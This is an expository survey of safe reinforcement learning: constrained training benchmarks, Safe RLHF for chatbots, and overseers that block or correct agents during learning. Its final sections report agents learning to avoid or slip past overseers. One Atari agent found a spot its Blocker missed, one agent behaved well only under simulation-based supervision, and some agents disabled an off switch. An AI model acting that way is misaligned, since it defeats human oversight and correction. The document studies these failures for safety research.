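### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common set of simulated tasks for measuring this trade-off. A point-like robot, a wheeled car or a four-legged "Doggo" has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazardous areas, fragile vases, pillars, moving objects and wrong buttons. The three robots, three objectives and two hazard densities combine to make 18 tasks. Each episode has 1,000 time steps, and a step with any unsafe contact has a safety cost of 1.

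Ray and colleagues compared two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with versions that learn a Lagrange multiplier. They also tested Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which recalculates the penalty at each update. The budget was 25 unsafe steps per episode. The table gives averages over the 18 tasks, with unconstrained PPO set to 1.

| Algorithm | Reward | Safety cost above the budget | Safety cost throughout training |
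|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The multiplier removed about 97% of PPO's excess safety cost but also 76% of its reward. TRPO lost 70% of its reward. CPO kept much more reward, but its safety cost stayed well above the limit, so its result doesn't show that the limit can be met with less loss of reward.

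The losses varied greatly between robots. With the point robot, TRPO's reward fell from 1.436 to 0.565. With Doggo, constrained PPO earned no reward, although unconstrained PPO had learned to make the robot run.

### Steadying the multiplier

Nobody knows the right price before training, so these algorithms learn it. After each round of practice, they update the multiplier by

new λ = max(0, λ + K(C − d)),

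where K sets the speed of adjustment. If the robot with two routes starts at λ = 0 and K is 1, it takes the fast route for six rounds while λ climbs to 4.5. It then switches to the slow route, and λ drifts down until the fast route looks better again. From then on, it takes the fast route in one round out of four. The long-run average is exactly 0.25, but the robot broke the limit in all of the first six rounds and keeps breaking it in every fourth round.

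Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this update as what engineers call integral control. It reacts only to the accumulated excess, so it responds late and then overshoots. They added the two other parts of a PID controller, a device common in industry:

λ = max(0, K_P × Δ + K_I × I + K_D × ∂).

Here Δ is the current excess over the limit, I is the running total of past excesses, which can't go below zero, and ∂ is the rise in safety cost since the previous round, or zero if it fell. The proportional term K_P × Δ makes the multiplier respond at once to a violation, and the derivative term K_D × ∂ raises the multiplier while the safety cost is still climbing towards the limit.

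In Safety Gym, the proportional term damped most of the oscillations. A faster integral controller could also remove them, but it made the multiplier swing between extremes and reduced the final reward. With the proportional term, agents earned high reward with few violations over all of training, which the older method did not achieve at any speed setting Stooke and colleagues tried. The derivative term also removed overshoot.

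They also addressed λ's dependence on the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the best policy stays the same but the right λ becomes ten times larger, and a controller tuned for the old rewards adjusts λ too slowly. They corrected this by rescaling the influence of safety cost to match that of reward. Learning was then nearly identical when they multiplied rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

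*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2021) points out that a slow multiplier can also reduce performance. Once the agent is back within its budget, λ takes time to fall, and until it does the agent is more cautious than necessary. The paper's method has no multiplier. Each update improves the reward if the agent is within the budget plus a small tolerance, and otherwise reduces the safety cost.

### CRAX and the current record

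*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven safety methods with unconstrained PPO on eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. The budget was again 25 per episode. The simulator runs on graphics processors and finished the evaluation in two weeks, whereas the usual Safety-Gymnasium software would have needed nearly a year. This speed allowed ten training runs per agent. Ray and colleagues had used three runs per task, which in CRAX would leave an average margin of error of about 40% of the score.

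The table covers the six tasks whose easiest level made unconstrained PPO exceed the budget. Safety costs are in brackets.

| Task | PPO without limit | PPO with multiplier | Best result within budget | Reward given up by the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals | 36.6 (100.4) | 34.3 (24.9) | 34.3 (24.9) | 6% |
| Push a block | 64.5 (227.7) | 26.6 (17.6) | 64.3 (24.4) | under 1% |
| Move in a circle | 127.0 (45.0) | 89.9 (25.3) | 114.5 (24.7) | 10% |
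| Reach with an arm | 205.9 (84.8) | 100.2 (23.9) | 176.6 (6.2) | 14% |
| Walk with some legs raised | 16.8 (59.5) | 15.5 (9.6) | 16.6 (12.1) | 1% |
| Run under a speed limit | 5,376 (1,153) | 2,443 (12.0) | 2,443 (12.0) | 55% |

On four of the six tasks, the best method lost at most 10% of the reward. These figures slightly understate the loss, because they come from the best of seven methods, chosen after the results were known. The speed limit reduced the reward by far the most, as expected when the reward comes from moving forward.

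Methods with the same safety cost can earn very different rewards. In the arm task, FOCOPS and P3O both ended with a safety cost of 24.6, but FOCOPS earned a reward of 149.4 and P3O earned 98.6. Replacing P3O with FOCOPS there would raise reward by about 50% with no loss of measured safety.

No method was best everywhere. Across all 24 combinations of task and difficulty, PPO with an ordinary multiplier stayed within the budget in 96% but had the highest reward of any safe method in only two. P3O had the highest reward in eight but stayed within the budget in 71%. The PID version of the multiplier stayed within the budget in 79%, but its four failures at the middle difficulty exceeded it by 1.5 units or less. During training on the easiest level, the PID version also violated the limit less than the ordinary version in every task where either violated it.

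Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO with a multiplier at budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the budget from 25 to 15 lost much more reward than loosening it from 25 to 35 gained. The robot with three routes shows the same pattern because, as its budget tightens, it first avoids the hazards it can avoid with the least loss of reward.

These methods fix the safety limit before training, so a user who later wants a stricter one has to train the agent again. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that learns from recorded behaviour and takes the desired safety limit as an input, so the user can change the limit after training.

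Other recent benchmarks test constrained learning on tasks other than simulated robots. HASARD (2025) uses a first-person shooter game, and SafeOR-Gym (2025) uses problems from operations research. Learning from images remains particularly difficult. When agents in CRAX learned from camera images instead of direct sensor readings, they earned less reward and were worse at keeping to the budget.

### How much of the loss is unavoidable

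The cost of a constraint is a difference between the two best possible policies, but experiments compare two trained ones, and training is imperfect. The measured loss is

cost of the constraint + training loss with the limit − training loss without it,

where a training loss is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent learned to earn. Suppose the careful route exists but the delivery robot never discovers it. The robot earns 7 instead of 10, so the measured loss is 3. Only 0.83 of that is due to the constraint. The other 2.17 is due to poor learning, and better training could recover it without any change to the budget.

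CRAX has clear cases of a constrained method earning more reward than an unconstrained one. At the middle level of the goal-reaching task, unconstrained PPO earned a reward of 30.0 with a safety cost of 97.3, while FOCOPS, which is constrained, earned 73.3 with a safety cost of 24.6. A limit can't raise the best possible reward, because every policy it allows is also available without it. Unconstrained PPO must therefore have been far from the best policy, so the difference between the two rewards doesn't measure how much reward the limit sacrifices.

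In the block-pushing task, an ordinary training setting had a large effect on reward. PPO's *clip* parameter limits how far one update can change the agent's behaviour. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1, the reward of PPO with a multiplier rose from 25.3 to 81.2, while the safety cost hardly changed (24.6 and 24.9). This exceeds the 64.5 that unconstrained PPO earned in the main comparison. Most of the original shortfall, which was more than half the unconstrained reward, therefore came from the clip setting rather than the constraint. The constraint's true effect on reward remains unknown, since unconstrained PPO might also improve with a lower clip.

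Constraints can make learning itself harder. An agent exploring among many hazards may learn to stand still before it learns to do the task. This may be what happened to Doggo. On two of the hardest CRAX tasks, agents did better when they practised on easier levels first.

Two safety methods can be compared without knowing the best possible unconstrained reward. Each method's reward would be subtracted from that same value, so the difference between their rewards at equal safety cost is enough.

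### What an average budget allows

An agent can average 25 unsafe steps per episode by taking 25 in every episode, or by taking none in 39 episodes and then being unsafe for all 1,000 steps of the fortieth. Either way, the agent meets the budget, but the second pattern is much more dangerous if harm grows faster than the number of unsafe steps, as it does when a machine can survive brief overheating but not an hour of it.

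Ray and colleagues describe alternatives to limiting the average safety cost. Designers can limit the probability of a very bad episode, the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes, or the expected cost in each separate situation. In the example, the worst 5% of episodes have an average safety cost of 25 for the first agent and 500 for the second.

A stricter kind of limit may reduce reward only slightly if good safe options exist. If the delivery robot may not take any route with more than 0.25 expected hazards, it can no longer offset the fast route's hazards by taking safer routes on other trips. This lowers its reward from 7 to 6 when it has only two routes, but only from 9.17 to 9 when the careful route is also available.

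### Who writes the safety-cost function

The budget limits only what the designer chose to count. In Safety Gym's goal task, the lower level has a vase in the scene, but hitting a vase counts against the budget only at the higher level. A robot that hits the vase on every trip could therefore have a perfect safety record at the lower level.

The form of the cost function matters too. Suppose a robot exceeds its speed limit by 0.1 metres per second for 100 time steps. A function that adds 1 for every step above the limit gives a safety cost of 100, four times a budget of 25. A function that adds the excess speed at each step gives 10, which is within the budget. CRAX supports both forms for its speed-limit task. The reward lost to the speed limit would differ between them, even with the same robot and limit.

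Critics of constrained learning argue that it only moves the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the safety cost. Ray and colleagues reply that safety costs can be learned from human judgments, just as rewards can. They also expect a rule such as not hitting people to carry over between tasks better than a reward for assembling a particular product.

Constant errors matter more in learned safety costs than in learned rewards. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the best policy. But Liu and colleagues note that a safety cost is compared with a fixed budget, so a small bias can make an agent unsafe or too cautious. If the robot with two routes overestimates hazards by 0.1 per trip, it behaves as if its budget were 0.15 and loses 0.4 of reward. If it underestimates them by 0.1, it gains 0.4 but breaks the limit.

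Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, find that a popular way of learning from human comparisons tends to underestimate the cost of unsafe behaviour. People say which of two episodes was safer, and a statistical model assigns costs that reproduce their choices. These costs can be wrong even when they rank the episodes correctly. Suppose nine episodes have a true cost of 10 each and one disaster has a cost of 300, for an average of 39. If the model gives the disaster a cost of 60, the ranking is still correct, but the average drops to 15 and appears to meet a limit of 25.

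Li and colleagues use a correction that pushes the estimated cost of unsafe episodes further above the limit. They prove that this gives more weight to very high costs than the usual method does, and report better safety and reward in simulated tasks. The proof doesn't show that the corrected costs are accurate, so too strong a correction could make an agent needlessly cautious.

### Constrained training of language models

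Developers commonly train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot learns to write answers that score well. A single score combines helpfulness and safety, which can conflict. A detailed answer to a question about becoming a serial killer follows the request better than a refusal but is more harmful.

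*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied a constraint instead. Crowdworkers ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each one safe or unsafe using 14 categories of harm. One model learned a reward from the helpfulness rankings, and another learned a safety cost from the harmlessness rankings and labels, with zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe. The chatbot then learned to maximise the reward while a Lagrange multiplier kept the average safety cost below a limit.

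The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and ran the procedure for three rounds, adding new adversarial prompts from the second round on. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to human labels. Human evaluators also rated the final model 364 points higher than the original for helpfulness on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. On the usual version of that scale, a gap of 364 points means the final model would be preferred in about 89% of comparisons.

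The constraint may have reduced performance despite that gain. The original model had none of the extra helpfulness training, so the comparison combines the benefit of that training with any loss from the constraint. Measuring that loss would require a model trained on the same helpfulness data without the constraint.

Dai and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the multiplier by comparing it with fixed penalties. They trained models with seven fixed weights on the safety cost, from 0.01 to 100. High and low weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the adjustable multiplier. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and its judgments elsewhere in the study broadly matched people's.

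Measured safety again depends on who defines it. Crowdworkers agreed with each other on safety only 66.5% of the time, though this was more often than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%). The final cost model correctly classified about 86% of test answers as safe or unsafe.

Later work has focused on the limit's use of an average. The original aim was to make every answer safe, but this was hard to achieve by reinforcement learning, so Dai and colleagues limited the average safety cost instead. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls the resulting problem "safety compensation", in which very safe answers can offset harmful ones. For example, if nine answers have a safety cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which meets a limit of zero. The nine may be more cautious than necessary,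 so the same average can hide both a harmful answer and a loss of helpfulness.

Training may also produce a model that only appears to meet the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a test after training that checks whether a statistical upper bound on the safety cost is within the limit. On three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the method produced safe models with high probability and could improve helpfulness and harmlessness over earlier methods. The test accounts for sampling error but not for errors in the cost model's harm scores.

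*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty but applies it only to safety cost above a limit, whereas the fixed weights that did worse earlier applied to all safety cost. With a penalty of 5 for every hazard, the robot with two routes always takes the slow route and gets a reward of 6. If the penalty applies only to average hazards above 0.25, the robot's best choice is the mix of routes, with a reward of 7. The penalty doesn't have to be exact, but it must be larger than 4, the reward the robot gives up for each hazard it avoids.

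The newest methods also move the trade-off from training to inference. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against safety cost while the language model produces an answer, without changing the model's parameters. A developer can then tighten or loosen the limit without retraining.

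## Overriding an agent while it learns

The constrained agents in Safety Gym and CRAX learned about safety partly by breaking their limits, which is tolerable in a simulator but not for a robot that works near people. An overseer can instead block individual dangerous actions from the start of training. Each override affects both what the agent achieves at that moment and what it learns, so it can raise or lower performance long afterwards.

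### A person who blocks catastrophes

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested this approach on agents learning three Atari games. In each game they declared one outcome a catastrophe:

- In Pong, the agent's paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen.
- In Space Invaders, the agent shoots its own defensive barriers.
- In Road Runner, the agent loses a life on the first level, usually by touching the Coyote that chases it.

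A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions. The researchers set its threshold to miss as few catastrophes as possible, which caused more false alarms. The Blocker then took over from the person, and the agent trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

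Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

The overseen agents still learned to play well. Saunders and colleagues found that they improved faster and reached much higher scores than agents that received the same kind of penalties but could carry out catastrophic actions. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of oversight on performance, which would require agents with neither penalties nor blocks. In Space Invaders, oversight could have reduced performance by blocking a useful tactic, in which the player shoots a slit through a barrier and attacks from behind it. However, the agent did not seem to use this tactic, and blocking it did not hurt its performance.

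The agents that received only penalties never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the reason was *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new learning overwrites old. Once an agent avoids the bottom of the screen, it stops receiving the penalties that taught it to do so. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. A Blocker therefore has to stay in place for as long as such an agent keeps learning.

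### Loopholes and labour

An early Blocker for Road Runner failed. An agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where it can earn more points than on the second. The Blocker stopped the agent from doing this in the usual way, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and stayed there until the Coyote killed it. The death rate rose almost as high as it was without oversight, probably because this position looked too different from the Blocker's training examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels and trained the Blocker again, which reduced deaths by a factor of 20.

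If a harmful action earns reward, training steers the agent towards the versions of it that the Blocker misses. The share of harmful actions that the Blocker catches early in training can therefore overstate how well it will protect later.

Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human time the method needs:

human time = time per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per frame, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 frames, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of such attempts, so the person had to work for about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames. Collecting 120 examples would then take 110 days of continuous work, so a safer agent makes it harder to train an automatic overseer.

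Games with rarer dangers would need even more labour. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might play for 100 million frames before reaching every room with a ledge it could fall from, and a person would need at least a year to watch all those frames. Saunders and colleagues conclude that their version of the method would not scale to such games.

Better data collection can reduce the labour considerably. After the overseer's first interventions in Space Invaders, the agent stayed at the left edge of the screen and rarely went near the other barriers. The researchers estimated that a person would have to watch for 70 hours to collect enough examples. They avoided this by starting some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

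### Shields built from a formal rule

If engineers can state exactly what must never happen, they may not need a person's examples. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe how to turn such a statement into a *shield*, a program that blocks unsafe actions:

1. Engineers write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time.
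2. They describe roughly how the environment can respond to each action.
3. An algorithm treats the problem as a game against an environment that may respond in the worst possible way. It finds every situation from which the agent can keep to the rule forever.
4. The shield allows an action only if every possible response leads to another of these situations.

One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. Once opened or closed, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to 6 litres could flow in before the valve can close again and the level must stay below 100.

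Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields have *minimum interference*, meaning that a shield blocks an action only if, according to the description of the environment, the action could lead to a violation that the agent can no longer prevent. *Follow the STARs* (2025) gives a similar definition and notes that shields have the practical advantage of working with an existing policy. If engineers build the rule into the policy instead, they have to produce the policy again whenever the rule changes.

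Even a shield that interferes as little as possible can block actions that are safe in the real world. Suppose the real inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres per second. Opening the valve at 95 litres would then be safe, because the level could rise only to 99.5, but the shield would still forbid it. A more accurate description of the tank would prevent these unnecessary blocks without weakening protection. Underestimating the inflow is dangerous. If the real inflow could reach 3 litres per second, the shield would still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow.

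Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in grid worlds, a driving simulation, the submarine game Seaquest and the water tank. The shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones and usually learned faster. In one grid world, penalising the agent for blocked actions led it to a worse route. The best result came from an agent that ranked three actions and let the shield choose the highest-ranked safe one, with no penalty for the others. Such an agent never has to learn which actions are unsafe, so the shield must stay on after training.

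*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) proposes weakening a shield when the agent stops making progress and restoring it afterwards. This gains performance by accepting more risk, which a more accurate description of the tank does not require.

### Comparing an action with the backup

In many environments every action carries some risk, and nobody can write a rule that guarantees safety. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, compare the agent's action with a *backup policy*, such as braking. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated chance of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes action a in situation s and the backup policy takes over afterwards. Let Q(s, μ) be the same chance if the backup policy μ also chooses the current action. The overseer intervenes when

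Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ) > η,

where η is a small threshold. The left side is called the *advantage*, although here a higher value means more danger.

For example, suppose η is 0.1 percentage points. On a dry road, braking leads to a crash 0.1% of the time and swerving sharply leads to one 5% of the time, so the overseer replaces the swerve with braking. On ice, braking leads to a crash 30% of the time and steering into a snowbank leads to one 20% of the time. The advantage rule lets the agent steer, whereas an overseer that blocked every action with a risk above 10% would replace the steering with braking and make a crash more likely.

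After an override, the backup policy brings the agent to safety, but the agent's training record ends with a reward of −1. Ordinary steps earn between 0 and 1, so the agent also loses any reward it could have earned later. This teaches the agent to avoid overrides, with the aim of removing the overseer after training. The multiplier in constrained learning also penalises unsafe behaviour but does not prevent it.

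Wagener and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward this method can lose:

V(best policy) − V(learned policy) ≤ 2P/(1 − γ) + ε.

V is the total reward over time, with each step counting γ times as much as the step before. P is the probability that the best policy would trigger an override, with early overrides counting more. ε is the loss from imperfect training on the penalised records.

If γ is 0.99, the highest possible total reward is 100. When the best policy would trigger an override 1% of the time, the rule can reduce the total by at most 2, apart from ε. At 20% the limit is 40. At 50% it is 100, the entire possible reward, so it guarantees nothing. The limit follows from the penalty for an override, which takes away 1 point plus at most 100 points of future reward. The formula rounds this maximum of 101 up to 200.

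This result shows that false alarms matter most when they block actions the best policy needs, because they can permanently lower the best reward the agent can reach. Blocking a harmless action that the best policy would never take may slow learning, but it doesn't lower that limit. Designers should therefore measure false alarms on the behaviour of a skilled agent as well as a beginner.

If the estimates are accurate and training is perfect, a second bound limits the learned policy's risk to at most η/(1 − γ) above the backup policy's. With γ at 0.99, even a threshold η of 0.1 percentage points allows up to 10 percentage points of extra risk, because small risks accumulate over many steps.

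In simulations of a point robot and a running robot called a half-cheetah, the method caused far fewer safety violations during training than constrained methods did. On the half-cheetah, its final performance was comparable to that of CPO, one of the constrained methods.

One version of the method based its overrides on a simple prediction of how high part of the half-cheetah would be after the next action. The agent had no violations during training but was consistently unsafe once the overrides ended. Wagener and colleagues think this rule sometimes blocked every available action, leaving the agent no safe alternative to learn. Versions that predicted several steps ahead produced agents that stayed safe.

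### A learner that surpasses its teacher

An overseer can also intervene to teach a task. Some methods let a *teacher*, such as an already trained program, take control whenever the learner's action differs too much from its own. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) shows why this holds back a learner with a mediocre teacher. Suppose the learner is driving behind a slow vehicle. Whenever it tries to overtake, the cautious teacher takes over and stays behind. The learner never completes the manoeuvre, so it can't discover that overtaking is better.

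Xue and colleagues intervene on estimated value instead. The teacher takes over only if

V(s) − Q(s, a) > ε.

Here V(s) is the total reward expected if the teacher drives from now on, and Q(s, a) is the total expected if the learner takes action a and the teacher drives afterwards. If V is 50 and ε is 2, the learner may overtake if Q for that action is 58, and may drift slightly within its lane if Q for drifting is 49. If the learner is about to leave the road and Q for that action is 10, the teacher takes over.

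Under this rule, the combined performance of learner and teacher can fall only a limited amount below the teacher's own, but there is no limit on how far it can rise above it. Each time the learner takes a better action than the teacher would have, the expected total rises, and these gains can add up over a whole journey. When intervention depends on disagreement instead, the possible improvement is limited too.

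The value rule is still biased towards the teacher's habits, because Q assumes that the teacher drives after the current action. If the teacher would drop back behind the slow vehicle, the first move of an overtaking manoeuvre appears to achieve nothing. With a small ε, the rule might then block that move, even though the learner would have overtaken successfully.

In a driving simulator, learners using this rule reached similar performance with strong, medium and weak teachers, and surpassed the imperfect ones. Two older intervention methods did much worse with medium and weak teachers. The value rule also led to fewer crashes and lane departures during training. Its intervention rate fell quickly, while that of a disagreement-based method stayed high.

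However, a learner that performs better than its teacher may be less safe. Designers can include safety in the value rule by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each crash. But if the penalty is 10, a learner that earns 20 more points than the teacher before penalties could cause two more crashes and still be within the proven bound. The lower number of crashes in the experiments is therefore evidence only about the tasks tested.

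### Whether the agent learns to avoid the overseer

An agent that learns from overrides may come to behave better, but it may also learn to avoid the overseer. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for bringing boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, its expected reward for going outside is only about 0.5, so it learns to stay inside.

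Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. *Q-learning* estimates an action's value by adding its immediate reward to the value of the best action available next. *Sarsa* instead adds the value of the action that actually comes next, even if an overseer chose it. Outside the warehouse, the best next action is carrying a box, worth 1, but half the time the actual next action is a shutdown, worth 0. Q-learning therefore estimates the value of going outside at about 1, and Sarsa at about 0.5.

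Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and ordinary Sarsa does not. Sarsa gains it with a small change that makes the update use an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action the overseer imposed. The proofs require some uninterrupted experience of every action, so the overseer can't interrupt with certainty from the start.

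Ignoring interruptions can lower an agent's reward. While people keep carrying it in from the rain, the Q-learning robot earns about 0.5 by going outside, when it could earn 0.6 by staying inside. If people later put up a roof, the Q-learning robot can immediately earn 1 outside, whereas the Sarsa robot would first have to learn that going outside had become worthwhile.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to any situation in which the executed action can differ from the one the agent chose. In one experiment, an agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and in 10% of cases it gets the one it didn't choose. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before any real task, a supervisor simulates the agent. If the simulated agent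 exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3.

| Learning method | Task chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it, but the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Sarsa using its own intended next action | Real | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it, but the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
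| Sarsa using the executed next action | Simulated | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it, but the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Works honestly | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |

The averages follow from the rewards and the 10% chance of getting the other task. An agent that worked honestly in both settings would average 1.8. In all 100 training runs, *evolution strategies*, which vary whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward, produced an agent that behaved well in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning may be preferable despite its low reward, because its behaviour makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

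A learning rule that ignores every change to its actions also ignores changes the agent should avoid. In another test, agents could drink whisky that made their later actions partly random. Q-learning did not disable its off switch but drank the whisky, while evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. To get both right, the designer has to specify for the learning algorithm which changes belong to the environment and which come from an overseer.

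These results also suggest that penalizing an agent for triggering overrides is safe when the agent has no way to influence the overseer. The agent can then learn from the penalty to avoid dangerous actions. But if it can disable a switch or find a blind spot, the penalty gives it an incentive to do so.

### Dependence on a safety filter

An agent may also learn to rely on an overseer. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, using filters that change any action that would take the system out of a safe region. They trained 880 agents with two learning algorithms, four types of filter or no filter, and several ways of telling the agent about corrections. They trained each combination with ten random seeds and tested the finished agents with the filter on and off.

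The researchers conclude that training an agent with a filter always risks making it dependent on the filter. The agent may do well with the filter on because the filter corrects its mistakes, then fail when the filter is off. A single test with the filter on would not reveal this.

Some of the filters switched to a backup controller when the agent was about to leave the safe region, and others changed its action only as much as needed to keep it inside. Switching worked best for learning, provided engineers had defined the safe region in advance. Minimum interference is therefore not always best during training, since the agent may learn more from a larger correction than from one that lets it continue almost as before.

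Hamilton and colleagues also tried to replicate earlier studies of safe learning. In some, the safe agents had easier starting positions or better-tuned settings than the ordinary ones. When they corrected for these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. Reports that overrides speed up learning are convincing only if both groups of agents learned under the same conditions.

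Dependence can be acceptable if the filter will always be present. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained controllers to wait as long as possible between updates. Across three simulated tasks, the average wait was 1.27 to 1.84 times as long with the filter and its penalty as without them. According to the study, this is because the controller can use the safety the filter provides. The filter thus improves performance, but if it failed, the controller might not be safe by itself.

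### Human effort as a budget

Robots outside simulators often need a person to take over, and each takeover takes time. *DAgger* methods, a family of imitation-learning techniques, turn the person's corrections into new training examples. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) limits the amount of human help and has the robot request it in unfamiliar or risky situations. KnowNo also limits requests for help, but ThriftyDAgger aims to improve the robot as well, so that it needs less help later.

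In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) extend the problem to fleets, in which a few remote operators supervise many robots. They propose measuring *return on human effort*, the fleet's performance relative to the amount of human help it uses. In experiments that included a simulation of 100 robots, their new method for assigning operators to robots scored up to 8.8 times as high on this measure as the comparison methods. They also tested the approach on four real robot arms with two remote operators.

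The measure works for comparing ways to use the same amount of help, but it can mislead when the amount varies. If a fleet completes 300 tasks with one hour of help and 400 with two, the second hour adds 100 tasks, which may be well worth an operator's time. Yet tasks per hour of help fall from 300 to 200, which makes the first option look better. A ratio based only on completed tasks also leaves out accidents.

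### When corrections repay their cost

A correction that prevents an accident may be worthwhile immediately. Other corrections have to improve later performance enough to justify the human time they take. If corrections take k minutes of human time and save g minutes on each later task, the time saved equals the time spent after k/g tasks.

For example, suppose an operator spends two hours correcting a robot, and its success rate rises from 80% to 90%. If each failure takes six minutes to fix, the improvement saves an average of 0.6 minutes per task, so the robot must do 200 tasks to save the two hours the operator spent. If 100 robots share the improved policy, each needs to do only two tasks. If the job changes after 50 tasks and the improvement doesn't carry over, a single robot saves only 30 minutes of the two hours.

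Recent experiments show that the result of overriding a robot depends heavily on how the robot learns from the corrections. The new method in *BEE* (2026) improved policies that were already strong and raised others from almost zero to a high success rate. On a phone-charging task, a rival method called RLT needed considerably more operator intervention for the same amount of robot practice, yet it ended with a worse policy than it started with.

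*Q-OIL* (2026) reports success rates 10 to 50% higher than other methods on three real-robot tasks, with almost 30% less human effort. Its method encourages the robot to explore around the situations that people corrected. This shows that some methods get more out of each correction, but comparing methods does not show whether any of them is worth the human time it uses.

Whether correcting a robot is worth a person's time also depends on what else the person could do with that time. *AutoIntervene* (2026) compared corrections with additional demonstrations of the whole task. After two rounds on seven tasks, robots trained on corrections succeeded more often on average than those trained on extra demonstrations. The automatic version needed about 74% less recorded control time. That figure may overstate the human effort saved if someone also has to watch the robot between corrections.

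*AutoIntervene* found that longer corrections can be less useful. People who decided for themselves when to return control sometimes kept correcting after the robot had recovered. The extra recordings diluted the useful data with situations the robot could already handle. The automatic system returned control as soon as the robot was back in a familiar situation, which raised the average success rate.

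The quality of the corrections matters too. *OHP-RL* (2026) points out that a robot that only imitates corrections is limited by how good they are and which situations they cover. *ROVE* (2026) treats human control of humanoid robots as a mixture of good and bad examples, because such complex bodies are hard to operate. It cites earlier work in which a mismatch between the robot's position and the operator's caused a sudden jump at takeover and worse performance afterwards. A smoother handover could avoid that loss without reducing the number of interventions.

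## Correcting language-model agents in the middle of a task

An operator who spends time correcting a learning robot may recover that time over many later tasks. An agent built on a language model usually doesn't learn from one task to the next, so a correction has to help enough within the current task to justify the interruption. The overseer is often a second model, called a *critic* or *monitor*, which reads the agent's steps and intervenes when it predicts that the task will fail. Experiments in 2026 showed that such a critic can predict failure accurately and still make the agent perform worse.

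### Rescues and disruptions

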